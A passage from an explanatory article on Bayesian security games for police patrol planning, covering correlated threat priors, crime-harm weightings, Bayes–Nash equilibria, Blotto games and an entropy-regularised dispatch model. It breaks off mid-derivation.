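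The example with two districts and a single patrol shows how much this can matter if severity varies by district. In either district, the group gains 1 from an unpoliced minor crime and 2 from an unpoliced major one, while the police lose 1 and 4, as before. Neither side gains or loses anything from a policed strike. The crime in each district has a 0.4 chance of being major. The group knows both of its sub-types, learns the coverage x of district 1, and strikes one district.

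If x = 1/2, the districts are equally risky, so the group goes wherever it can commit a major crime. The police lose 2 on average if the group has such an opportunity in at least one district and 1/2 if it has none.

If x = 2/3, every type prefers district 2 except a group whose only major opportunity is in district 1. That group is indifferent, because it expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 in district 1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 in district 2. We can again assume that an indifferent group does what suits the police. Every type then strikes district 2, and the police lose 2/3 if the opportunity there is minor and 8/3 if it is major.

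| How the sub-types are related | Chance that both are minor | Expected loss at x = 1/2 | Expected loss at x = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both major or both minor | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| Never both major | 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.47 |

The better of these two coverages is optimal, although x = 1/3 does as well as x = 2/3 because the districts are alike. The marginals are 0.4 in every row, yet the police should split the patrol evenly in the first two rows and favour one district in the third. If they assume independence but the group never has two major opportunities, they choose x = 1/2 and lose 1.70 instead of 1.47, about 16 percent more.

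Positive correlation helps the police at x = 1/2. The group can use only one opportunity a night, so it gains nothing from a second major one. The police do worse when the group is more likely to have at least one major opportunity, and for given marginals that chance is lowest when the major opportunities occur together.

If the group could strike both districts on the same night, it would not have to compare them, so the marginals would again be enough to calculate the expected loss. That loss would be 2.2(1 − x) + 2.2x = 2.2 in all three rows, wherever the police sent the car.

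### Payoffs that interact

Losses from attacks on several targets may not be additive either. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives the example of a computer network with 20 nodes. The network's value is the sum of the squared sizes of its connected parts, so the intact network is worth 20² = 400. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone destroys 39 units, but removing both splits the network and destroys 238. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone destroys 75, and removing both destroys 142, slightly less than the sum of the separate losses.

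A defender who added up the separate values would value the first pair at 78 and the second at 150, and would protect the first with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.66. With the true values, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.63 and 0.37, so adding the values leads the defender to favor the wrong pair.

Something similar could happen if two major crimes occurred in one night and the city had only enough detectives and ambulances for one. In the three-district example with the patrol in district 1, if the police lose an extra 5 when districts 2 and 3 both suffer major crimes, the expected loss rises from 4.4 to 5.2 under the independent prior and to 6.0 under the correlated one. The marginals alone are not enough to determine which figure is correct.

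*Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) defines targets as independent if the defender's payoff depends only on which target the attacker strikes and how well that target is defended. This is a condition on payoffs, whereas an independent prior is a condition on probabilities, and a model can have either without the other. When the condition on payoffs fails, the defender must in principle consider every combination of security measures across all targets.

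### Evidence that spreads between districts

Even if losses add up and the group acts separately in each district, the marginals are enough only until the police learn something. Suppose they arrest the group's members in district 1 and find plans for a major robbery. Under the independent prior, this doesn't change the probabilities for district 2, where the expected loss from an unpoliced night stays at 2.2. Under the correlated prior, the chance that the group plans a major robbery in district 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the expected loss rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4.

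If another part of the city would lose 3 a night without a patrol, the first police force should send the car there and the second should send it to district 2, even though the day before they agreed about the expected loss in every district. An analyst who expects to update the plan as evidence comes in therefore needs to consider correlation from the start, even if it makes no difference on the first night.

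### One group, several gangs or a list

The same table of eight types can describe different sets of opponents. In one model, a single group operates in all three districts and knows its whole type. It can compare the districts, concentrate its people in the weakest, or stay quiet in one while it prepares something in another.

In another model, each district has its own gang, and each gang knows only its own severity. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender facing n attackers, each with K possible types. An attacker's payoff depends on its own type and action and on what the defender does, but not on the other attackers. Each gang can therefore decide without considering the others, and a patrol that moves into district 1 does not push that district's gang into district 2. The defender's payoff may still depend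 on the combination of the gangs' actions, in which case the joint prior over the gangs' types matters to the police but not to the gangs.

If the gangs affect each other, for instance by competing for the same buyers, each has to estimate what the others are like. Under the correlated prior, a gang that knows it is major puts a probability of 0.8 on the gang in the next district being major too, whereas a single group operating in both districts would know its type in each.

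The problem is also much larger with a single group than with three local gangs. On any night, the criminals may strike or leave alone each of the three districts. A single group therefore has eight possible actions and eight types, which gives 8⁸ = 16,777,216 plans. A local gang has two actions and two types, which gives four plans, so the three gangs have only 64 combinations of plans. This difference also affects how fast a defender can learn the type probabilities from experience.

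In a third model, the police replace the product with a list of possible attackers, each with a complete description and a probability. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) does this for battlefields, where chance picks one of m complete sets of valuations. The original patrol game does it too, since its minor group and major group each have a full set of payoffs for both districts. Five known networks make five types, whether the city has three districts or twenty, and the list automatically includes any correlation between districts.

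Any attacker missing from a list of types has a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Europol's list of threatening networks changes quickly, so this is a real danger for police. A product of sub-types at least includes combinations that nobody has seen yet. It may be sensible to list the well-known groups and use a product, with rough marginal probabilities, for everyone else.

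### Putting a number on severity

The labels "minor" and "major" have no numerical meaning until the police assign losses to them. Hu and colleagues number the two levels 1 and 2 and use those numbers as multipliers in the payoffs, so a given criminal action counts twice as much if it is major. The patrol game uses losses of 1 and 4. Both pairs of numbers are convenient, but neither comes from data.

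Two levels can be enough even though real crimes vary more widely. If burglars and car thieves would react to patrols the same way, the police can treat them as one sub-type with the average loss, because the expected loss depends only on that average. The analyst should add a level when two kinds of criminal would go to different places. A difference in harm alone justifies another level only if the police expect to learn which kind they face.

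Published indices can supply the losses. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index scores each offence by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point. Homicide starts at 15 years, or 5,475 points, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*. The index also converts fines and unpaid work into days.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) bases the weights in its Crime Severity Score on the sentences that courts in England and Wales actually pass. In the shoplifting example in ONS (2016), 19 percent of those sentenced went to prison for an average of 56 days, 24 percent received community orders that ONS counts as 8 days each, and 17 percent paid fines worth about one day's income. Multiplying each share by its days and adding the results gives a weight of 13. For murder, ONS uses a fixed 30 years.

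The two indices often disagree. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, set out their weights side by side:

| Offence | Cambridge index | ONS score |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 2 | 13 |
| Burglary of a building other than a home | 10 | 117 |
| Burglary of a home | 19 | 438 |
| Robbery of a person | 365 | 746 |
| Murder, manslaughter and infanticide | 5,475 | 7,979 |

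Only the ratios between weights affect what the police should do. A robbery counts for about 19 home burglaries on the Cambridge index and fewer than two on the ONS score. Ashby calculated that home burglary makes up 2.1 percent of all crime harm in England and Wales by the first measure and 16.1 percent by the second.

The Cambridge researchers prefer sentencing guidelines because actual sentences partly reflect the offender's record. Ashby replies that actual sentences may capture something the guidelines miss, such as the vulnerable victims typical of some kinds of burglary, and finds no clear reason to prefer either index. Both indices treat all crimes in a category as equally serious, and neither counts unreported crimes.

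Some of the numbers are also partly a matter of convention. By the time the Cambridge index was due for its February 2026 update, rising wages had changed how long an offender would need to work to pay a fine. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing nevertheless kept the scores for fines at 1, 2 and 3, partly to keep them below those for community orders and partly to save police forces from changing their databases (*What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*).

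The choice of index can change where police should patrol. Suppose that in the two-district game where the group chooses a target, "minor" means burgling a shop and "major" means burgling a home. A major crime is then 3.7 times as bad as a minor one under the ONS weights, close to the 4 in the example, but only 1.9 times as bad under the Cambridge weights. If the group never has two major opportunities at once, the best coverage of district 1 switches from 1/2 to 2/3 when this ratio passes 2.25. Police should therefore favour district 1 if they use the ONS score, but split the patrol evenly if they use the Cambridge index.

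A police force mainly concerned with its own workload might use costs instead. The UK government's *Police costs methodology* puts the police response at £577,530 for a homicide and £1,250 for a home burglary, a ratio of about 460. The homicide-to-burglary ratio is about 290 on the Cambridge index and 18 on the ONS score.

All these weights belong in the police's payoffs. They don't measure what a crime is worth to the group, which may earn more from a hundred stolen phones than from one violent robbery. The police need a separate estimate of the group's payoffs to predict where it will strike.

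## The first view: neither side sees the other's choice

Suppose the police decide each evening where to station the patrol car overnight, and tell only its crew. A criminal group then has to pick a district without knowing where the car is, and the police have to place the car without knowing where the group will go. Each side therefore has to work out what the other is likely to do. On the first view, this is the game the police should solve.

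### Why a secret patrol calls for an equilibrium

A group can respond to a patrol plan only if it has had time to study it. Most of the networks on Europol's 2026 list were not on the 2024 list, and a group that is new to a city has not spent weeks watching patrol cars. Police also move cars when officers fall ill or a tip comes in, so a lookout who averages a month of sightings may be mixing several old plans together. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, think the commitment model suits attackers who can learn the defence by watching it repeatedly, and suggest that Nash equilibrium may be the better choice otherwise. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that defenders are often unsure which case they are in.

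Secrecy also makes some good plans impossible for the police to stick to. Against a group known to be minor, the police did best by covering district 1 on three nights out of four, because the group then kept striking district 1 and usually met the patrol. But if the group is sure to strike district 1 and nobody can check where the car goes, the police would rather send it there every night and lose nothing. The group can predict this and would strike district 2 instead. When choices are hidden, the police therefore need a plan that they would still choose after predicting the group's response, which an equilibrium provides.

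### The definition

Write σ for the defender's mixed strategy and τ(θ) for what type θ does, which may also be random. Let L be the defender's expected loss and U the attacker's expected payoff. The pair (σ\*, τ\*) is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if

σ\* minimises Σ_θ μ(θ) × L(σ, τ\*(θ), θ) over all σ, and

for every type θ, τ\*(θ) maximises U(σ\*, τ, θ) over all τ.

With K types there are K + 1 conditions, one for the defender and one for each type. In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025) write their game in this form, as a set of linked optimisation problems. The uncertain player minimises its average cost over the opponent's possible objectives, and each version of the opponent minimises its own cost against that same player. An analyst has to solve the problems together because each depends on the solutions to the others.

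The prior μ appears only in the defender's condition. A group that knew the coverage could choose a target without considering the prior. When the group can't see the coverage, it has to deduce it, and for that it needs to know what the police believe. The assumption of a common prior gives the group this knowledge. The third view drops that assumption.

### When an equilibrium exists

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when there are finitely many allocations, targets and types, but many defenders choose amounts instead, such as how to divide 100 patrol hours among several districts.

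With finitely many types, a game of this kind has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises if it meets the following conditions. Each side's set of possible allocations must be compact (bounded and including its own edges) and convex (any blend of two possible allocations is also possible). Each side's expected payoff must be continuous, and concave in that side's own allocation, so that extra hours in a district never bring increasing returns. Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan published theorems of this kind in 1952.

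Their theorems allow payoffs that are only quasi-concave, which roughly means single-peaked. This is less useful to a defender who faces several types, because the defender's payoff is a weighted sum over those types. Summing preserves concavity, but a sum of single-peaked functions can have several peaks.

If the payoffs are continuous but not concave, an equilibrium still exists when the players can randomise. If the types also vary continuously, as when a group's budget can be any amount of money, further conditions are needed. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) refers to a 2003 paper by Adam Meirowitz for these. In many contests, however, the side that sends even slightly more than its opponent wins everything, so the payoff is not continuous and the 1952 theorems do not apply.

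### Solving the two-district game

In the game with one patrol and two districts, a major group is indifferent between the districts at x = 1/3 and a minor group at x = 3/4. These two numbers divide the possible defences into ranges, and we can rule out nearly all of them.

If x is below 1/3, both types strike district 1. The police would then want the car there every night, so x could not be below 1/3. If x is above 3/4, both types strike district 2. The police would then want the car in district 2 every night, so x could not be above 3/4.

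Between 1/3 and 3/4, a minor group strikes district 1 and a major group strikes district 2. The police would lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average by leaving district 1 unpoliced and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by leaving district 2 unpoliced, so they would again want the car in district 2 every night. The same is true at exactly 3/4, where a minor group may strike either district but a major group still strikes district 2.

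Only x = 1/3 remains. A minor group strictly prefers district 1 there, and a major group is willing to strike either. Let s be the probability that a major group strikes district 1. The police will split their patrol only if an unpoliced night costs the same in both districts:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 × s = 0.4 × 4 × (1 − s)

This gives 0.6 + 1.6s = 1.6 − 1.6s, so s = 5/16. Everyone's choice can now be checked:

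| Player | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor group's expected payoff from striking | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 |
| Major group's expected payoff from striking | 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 | 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Police's expected loss if the car is there | 1.6 × 11/16 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 1.6 × 5/16 = 1.1 |

The minor group does best by striking district 1, and neither the major group nor the police can gain by switching. The police's expected loss is 1.1, half of the 2.2 they would lose with no patrol.

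The weak point of this solution is the major group's 5/16 probability of striking district 1. The group gets 2/3 wherever it strikes, so it has no reason to choose that probability over another. The 5/16 comes only from the requirement that the police have no reason to move the car. At x = 1/3, the police would lose 0.93 if the group always struck district 2 and 1.47 if it always struck district 1. If Harsanyi's small private disturbances explain the randomising, 5/16 is roughly the share of major groups that strike district 1. For one group on one night, the police should treat the expected loss of 1.1 as an average over what they might face.

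The police must hide where the car is tonight, but they need not hide the coverage. A group that found out that x = 1/3 could not do better, because it is already playing a best response to x = 1/3. Security engineers use "security by obscurity" for defences that fail once an attacker learns how they work. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) analyses this practice with the same equilibrium concept. An equilibrium patrol does not depend on that kind of secrecy, but it does depend on a good source of random numbers.

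### How the defence depends on the prior

Let p be the probability that the group is major. If a minor group would choose district 1 and a major group district 2, the police face an average loss of 1 − p in district 1 and 4p in district 2. The two losses are equal at p = 0.2, where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

| Probability of "major" | Coverage of district 1 | Chance that a minor group strikes district 1 | Chance that a major group strikes district 1 | Expected loss |
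|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3/4 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.19 | 3/4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.785 |
| 0.21 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.815 |
| 0.40 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.70 |

When the probability is above 0.2, the threat in district 2 outweighs the threat in district 1, and the police shift coverage toward district 2 until a major group becomes indifferent, at x = 1/3. Below 0.2, the threat in district 1 is greater, and they shift coverage toward it until a minor group becomes indifferent, at x = 3/4. At exactly 0.2, every coverage from 1/3 to 3/4 is part of an equilibrium. Two analysts who put the probability at 0.19 and 0.21 would therefore recommend very different patrols, even though they expect nearly the same loss.

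Away from the jump, the coverage does not respond to the prior. Between p = 0.21 and p = 0.80 the probability of the major threat nearly quadruples, but the car still spends one night in three in district 1. The coverage has to make one type of group indifferent between the districts, so it depends on what that group wants. The police's losses and beliefs determine which type has to be indifferent and how often that type strikes each district. Many people find this the least intuitive feature of mixed equilibria, and it will also surprise a police chief who expects a rising threat in district 2 to bring more patrols there.

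The losses do affect where the jump comes. If the police lose k times as much from a major crime as from a minor one, the defence changes at p = 1/(1 + k). With shop burglary as the minor crime and home burglary as the major one, the jump comes at p = 0.21 under the ONS weights and 0.34 under the Cambridge ones. Police who believed that p = 0.3 would favour district 2 under the ONS weights and district 1 under the Cambridge ones.

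### What the police gain by finding out the type

The last column of the table equals (1 + 3p)/2 on both sides of the jump. Because this formula is linear in p, learning the group's type does not reduce the police's average loss if the group knows they have learned it. The equilibrium loss is 1/2 against a known minor group and 2 against a known major group, so the average is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, the same as before. The police adjust their patrol to the type, but the group expects this and adjusts as well.

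Knowing the type helps the police much more if the group is unaware that they know it. Suppose an informer tells the police the type and the group acts as before. Against a minor group, the police send the car to district 1 and lose nothing. Against a major group, they send it to district 2 and lose 4 × 5/16 = 1.25. Their average loss falls from 1.1 to 0.5.

Palafox and colleagues study a defender who can spread sensors across possible threats before the game begins. They assume what they call a worst case, in which the opponent sees both how the sensors are arranged and what they detect. In the two-district game, this assumption eliminates the sensors' entire benefit. That result is specific to the example, but it suggests that police should consider whether a group knows what the police know, as well as how good their intelligence is.

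### Conitzer's open problem

With two districts and two attacker types, an equilibrium can be found by hand, but a city with fifty districts and ten cars has about ten billion ways to place the cars. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether a computer can always find an equilibrium quickly in what he calls a Bayesian simple security game.

The game has a set T of targets, and the defender protects r of them. Each attacker type θ has a known probability. The attacker learns its type and then strikes one target t. If t is unprotected, the defender gets u₁⁰(t) and the attacker gets u₂⁰(θ, t). If t is protected, they get u₁¹(t) and u₂¹(θ, t). Protection never hurts the defender or helps the attacker, so u₁⁰(t) ≤ u₁¹(t) and u₂⁰(θ, t) ≥ u₂¹(θ, t).

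The defender's payoffs in this model depend on the target but not on the attacker's type, whereas the police lose four times as much to a major group. We can fit the police example to the model by moving the severity into the probabilities. The police's best response depends on each type's probability and severity only through their product, which is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for a major group and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the other type. These products, and therefore the equilibrium, stay the same if the probabilities become 8/11 and 3/11 and the police lose 2.2 from any unpoliced strike. The conversion works whenever severity multiplies the loss by the same factor in every district.

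Conitzer asks whether an algorithm can find a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The input lists every type explicitly, so even such an algorithm would not make a game with a large product of sub-types easy to solve.

#### An algorithm that seems fast

Li and colleagues give an algorithm that always finds an equilibrium, but they could not prove that it is always fast. It begins with no patrols, when every type of attacker strikes its favourite target. It then adds protection a little at a time, keeping the game in equilibrium throughout. When a type becomes indifferent between targets, the algorithm may shift some of that type's attacks so that the defender is again willing to add protection.

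In the two-district game, the algorithm starts with a minor group attacking district 1 and a major group attacking district 2. The expected harm is 0.6 in district 1 and 1.6 in district 2, so all the early protection goes to district 2. When coverage there reaches 1/2, a major group expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 from attacking it, the same as from attacking an unguarded district 1. The algorithm then shifts the major group's attacks toward district 1 until the group strikes there with probability 5/16, which makes the harm at stake 1.1 in each district.

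Half of the patrol is still unused. To keep a major group indifferent, each extra unit of coverage in district 2 requires two units in district 1. The remaining half therefore adds 1/3 to district 1 and 1/6 to district 2, bringing their coverages to 1/3 and 2/3.

Li and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 652 rounds for a game this small. In general, the bound grows exponentially with the number of types times the number of targets. But in tests on randomly generated games, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game. This is encouraging, though random games may miss the hard cases.

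Another option is to settle for an approximate equilibrium. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type. It finds strategies from which no type of either player can gain more than 0.191 in normalised payoffs by switching. That bound is too loose for planning most patrols, and it does not cover a group choosing among three or more districts.

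#### Why commitment is harder to compute

The best strategy to commit to is usually easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game with every strategy written out, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best commitment, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

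Li and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian security game is NP-hard, even if each attacker type strikes only one target. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. A defender who commits has to consider how each change in coverage might send several types to new targets at once, and the possible combinations multiply. In an equilibrium, by contrast, the defender takes the attacks as given and needs to know only the total probability of a strike on each target.

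#### Which equilibrium to play

A game can have several equilibria, so the police might prepare for one while the group plays another. Equilibria are interchangeable if the defence from any one of them also forms an equilibrium with the group's plan from any other. In that case, the police can choose the defence from any equilibrium.

Li and colleagues stated in 2016 that all games of this type have interchangeable equilibria. Conitzer's note limits the claim to generic games, citing a 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. This excludes games whose numbers balance exactly, such as the two-district game at p = 0.2. Estimates of crime rates and losses are unlikely to balance exactly, so the restriction should rarely matter in practice.

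#### Attempts to solve it

Conitzer first circulated the problem in 2015. In mid-2026 he gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found some approaches and solved special cases but not the problem itself, according to his post *More on AI and math*. Alongside it he had posed a second problem, about designing mechanisms for group decisions. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell soon got the same model to solve that one in about an hour, as Conitzer describes in *Even more on AI and math*. No solution to the security problem seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but one may come soon, given how quickly the model solved the other problem.

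### Blotto games with private valuations

In a patrol game, a district is either protected or not, whereas in a Colonel Blotto game, whichever side sends more force to a battlefield wins it. The Blotto literature is the main source of formulas that turn a vector of private information into an allocation.

In the simplest case, as in Adamo and Matros's model, a player's only private information is their budget. Ewerhart and Kovenock (2021), in *A Class of N-Player Colonel Blotto Games with Multidimensional Private Information*, explain that a player with a larger budget sends more to every battlefield in the same proportions. If a player with 10 units divides them 5, 3 and 2, the same player with 20 units would send 10, 6 and 4. The player's type affects only the scale of the allocation, so the problem has one dimension however many battlefields there are.

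Private valuations are harder, because a player who cares more about one battlefield has to take force from another. Kovenock and Roberson found a solution in 2011 for three battlefields and two players who each have a budget of 1. Each player's valuations v₁, v₂ and v₃ are a random point on the part of the sphere v₁² + v₂² + v₃² = 1 where all three are positive. In equilibrium, each player sends v_j² to battlefield j. A player with valuations of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 sends 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

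To check this, suppose that the opponent follows the rule. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere in three dimensions is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. The opponent's force on any battlefield is therefore the square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a force of b beats it with probability √b. The player chooses b₁, b₂ and b₃, which sum to 1, to maximise

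v₁√b₁ + v₂√b₂ + v₃√b₃

At the best allocation, moving a little force from one battlefield to another doesn't raise the expected payoff, so v_j/(2√b_j) must be the same for all three battlefields. Each b_j is therefore proportional to v_j². Since the squares sum to 1, b_j = v_j², and the rule is a best response to itself. The player in the example expects a payoff of 1, compared with 0.96 from dividing the force evenly and 0.67 from sending everything to one favourite.

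Ewerhart and Kovenock extended the result to N players and M battlefields, if M is at least N + 1. Each player sends v_jᵖ to battlefield j, where v_j is the player's private valuation of that battlefield and p = (M − 1)/(M − N), so players send more force to the battlefields they value more. With two players and three battlefields, p = 2, as in the original solution. With two players and 21 battlefields, p is about 1.05, and players divide their force almost in proportion to their valuations. With three players and four battlefields, p = 3, and a player sends eight times the force to a battlefield it values twice as much.

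### Why the formulas need special priors

The derivation for three battlefields used two facts about the sphere. The valuations are spread evenly, which makes the chance of winning exactly √b, and their squares sum to 1 for every type, so every type uses its whole budget. If the three valuations were instead independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning would not be √b, and squaring would not be a best response.

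In general, let F(b) be the probability that a force of b wins a battlefield, and let f be its slope. The best allocation satisfies f(b_j) × v_j = λ for every battlefield that receives force, where λ is the number that makes the allocations add up to the budget. But F depends on how opponents of every type allocate their force, which is the rule the analyst is trying to find. Each type also has its own λ. Ewerhart and Kovenock note that nobody knows the general solution, even with extra assumptions that make the functions smooth. They choose a prior that makes F a power of b and λ the same for every type, so that the equation can be solved by hand.

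This prior can be relaxed somewhat because multiplying all of a player's valuations by the same number does not change the player's best choice. Only the ratios between valuations have to follow the special distribution. Those ratios still involve continuous valuations, so a prior over "minor" and "major" in each district does not fit.

Less restrictive priors are enough when one side is much stronger. With M battlefields, a player with more than M times the force of every rival can spread it evenly and win everywhere. Ewerhart and Kovenock also solve a closer case with two players. Suppose there are three battlefields and the stronger player has 2.8 times the weaker one's force. The stronger player sends slightly more than the rival's whole force to each of the two battlefields it values most, and the rest to the third. The weaker player sends its whole force to the battlefield it values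 most, and wins there if the stronger player values that battlefield least, which has a probability of 1/3. This is an equilibrium as long as the valuations are distributed in the same way across battlefields, without ties.

These solutions mostly give every player private valuations and treat the players alike. Police usually face a one-sided problem, in which the group knows what the police want to protect but the police don't know what the group wants. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* comes closer to this, because it models a strong uninformed side against a weaker informed one. Suppose there are two battlefields, worth 3/4 and 1/4, and only the weaker side knows which is which. If it has 60 percent as much force as its opponent, it still loses on average in equilibrium, but it loses 1/4 instead of the 1/2 it would lose if neither side knew.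 This solution requires the two possibilities to be equally likely, and the researchers could not find one for other priors.

An analyst without a formula can divide the forces into whole units and compute an equilibrium. There are about ten million ways to allocate 20 patrol cars among ten districts, but efficient algorithms exist for two players whose payoffs always sum to the same amount. For other payoffs, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* that finding even a close approximation of an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only two battlefields.

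This matters for policing because a group's gain from a crime rarely equals the harm it does. The minor group in the two-district game gains three times as much in district 1 as in district 2, while the police lose the same in both. However, Pollatos and Kontogiannis's hardness proof uses elaborate payoffs. They also give an efficient approximation method for games in which the part of the payoffs that is not pure conflict has a simple enough structure.

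## Police dispatch against groups whose crimes may be minor or major

Blotto games are hard to solve partly because a battlefield goes entirely to whichever side sends more force. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in their model of police dispatch by making every payoff change smoothly with the number of police sent. Each side's best response then has a formula that works for any prior over minor and major crimes. They posted the draft in March 2024 and do not seem to have published a later version. It contains several errors, including some slips that a reader can correct and others that affect what the model means.

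### From shipping goods to sending police

The model comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving resources from sources to destinations as efficiently as possible. Here the sources are police stations and the destinations are districts. Station j sends an amount x_jq of police to district q, and the total it sends cannot exceed its capacity. Each station-district pair has a base weight w_jq, the value of a unit of police from that station in that district before accounting for the criminals.

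Hughes and Chen (2021), in *Resilient and Distributed Discrete Optimal Transport with Deceptive Adversary*, added an attacker to a problem of this kind. The destinations report their weights to a planner, and the attacker falsifies some of the reports, for example by changing a 5 to a 3. The attacker wants to reduce the planner's total payoff, but large changes would be noticed, and each unit of change reduces the attacker's own payoff by c. Lowering a weight by one unit reduces the planner's payoff by the amount sent along the corresponding route, so the attacker lowers a weight only if the planner is sending more than c units along that route.

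In that game, each side knows what the other wants. Hu, Chen and colleagues replace the false reports with actual crime and add a hidden type. The type consists of the severity θ_q in each district (1 for minor, 2 for major), with an independent prior. The group chooses how much crime to commit, called the intensity ξ.

### The dispatcher's best response

The dispatcher chooses the amounts x_jq to maximise

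Σ_θ μ(θ) × Σ_jq [w_jq + θ_q × ξ_jq(θ)] × x_jq − λ × Σ_jq x_jq × ln x_jq

The first part adds severity-weighted crime to the base weight, so police are worth more where the group does more harm. The payoffs add up over districts, so the dispatcher needs only the marginal probabilities of severity. M_jq denotes the base weight plus the expected value of θ_q × ξ_jq.

The last part is an entropy term, which rewards the dispatcher for spreading police out, and λ sets the strength of the reward. Without this term, each station would send all its police to the district where M_jq is highest.

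In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) proposed adding an entropy term to transport problems, mainly to make them faster to solve. The ordinary problem is a linear program, which becomes too slow to solve when there are more than a few hundred sources or destinations. With the entropy term, repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table finds the answer several orders of magnitude faster.

To find the dispatcher's best response, consider sending slightly more police from station j to district q. Each extra unit adds M_jq to the first part of the payoff and changes the entropy term by −λ(ln x_jq + 1). It also uses up capacity, whose value in its best other use is the station's price, p_j. At the best allocation the gain equals the price:

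M_jq − λ(ln x_jq + 1) = p_j

Solving for x_jq gives

x_jq = exp((M_jq − p_j)/λ − 1)

The Lagrange multiplier on a station's capacity is zero if the station has police to spare. Otherwise it takes the value that makes the station's allocations add up to its capacity. Cuturi's problem fixes both the amount leaving each source and the amount reaching each destination, so its solution has multipliers for both sources and destinations, as *Optimal transport problems regularized by generic convex functions* (2020) sets out. The police model limits only the amount leaving each station, so each station can find its own allocation in one step, without repeated rescaling.

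Hu and colleagues' example has two stations, with capacities of 4 and 3, and three districts. Station 1's base weights for the districts are 1, 3 and 5. If there is no criminal group and λ = 3, the formula with a price of zero gives allocations of exp(−2/3), exp(0) and exp(2/3), or about 0.51, 1.00 and 1.95. They total 3.46, so the station keeps 0.54 of its 4 units in reserve.

Compared with its base weight for district 1, station 2's weight is three higher for district 2 and one lower for district 3. Only these differences matter, because the station uses all of its capacity. The amounts it sends to districts 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 to e to e^(−1/3), which gives about 0.68, 1.84 and 0.48 when scaled to its capacity of 3.

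It is odd that station 1 keeps police back, since sending them costs nothing and every district has a positive weight. The cause is the entropy term, which does more than spread police out. For a district with a weight of zero, it is highest when the station sends 1/e, or about 0.37 units, and it falls if the station sends more. A larger λ therefore makes station 1 send fewer police in total:

| λ | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total sent, out of 4 |
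|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.51 |

A dispatcher who chose λ = 10 to get an even spread would leave more than half of the station's police idle. The simplest fix is to require each station to send all its police. At λ = 3, station 1 would then send 0.59, 1.16 and 2.25, in the same proportions as before.

The entropy term rewards the dispatcher for spreading police out, even if there is no group at all. Unlike randomising, it doesn't make patrols unpredictable, because the dispatcher still sends definite amounts. The model doesn't justify the value of λ, so the choice needs a separate reason, for example that residents object to having no police nearby.

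### Punishment and the group's best response

The group's side of the model draws on the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time. If the offender gets Y from the crime, is convicted with probability p and suffers a punishment worth f, the expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

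where U is the value that the offender places on each outcome. Raising either p or f makes crime less attractive.

The number of police affects p, the probability of punishment. According to Thaler's *An Econometric Analysis of Property Crime* (1975), Becker's student Isaac Ehrlich proposed that the share of crimes the police solve rises with spending on law enforcement and falls with the amount of crime per person. Ehrlich's example of the second effect was a riot, in which the police arrest relatively few of the people involved. Hu and colleagues represent both effects with the term x^β1 × ξ^(−β2), where β1 and β2 are positive, so p rises with the number of police and falls with the amount of crime.

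For one station and one district, dropping the subscripts, the version of the group's problem that has an interior solution is to minimise

θ × ξ × x + κ × x^β1 × ξ^(−β2)

where κ sets how heavy the punishment is. The first part is the severity-weighted crime that meets the police, and it grows with intensity. The second shrinks with intensity, as in a riot. At the best intensity, the effects of a small change in ξ cancel out:

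θ × x = β2 × κ × x^β1 × ξ^(−β2 − 1)

This gives

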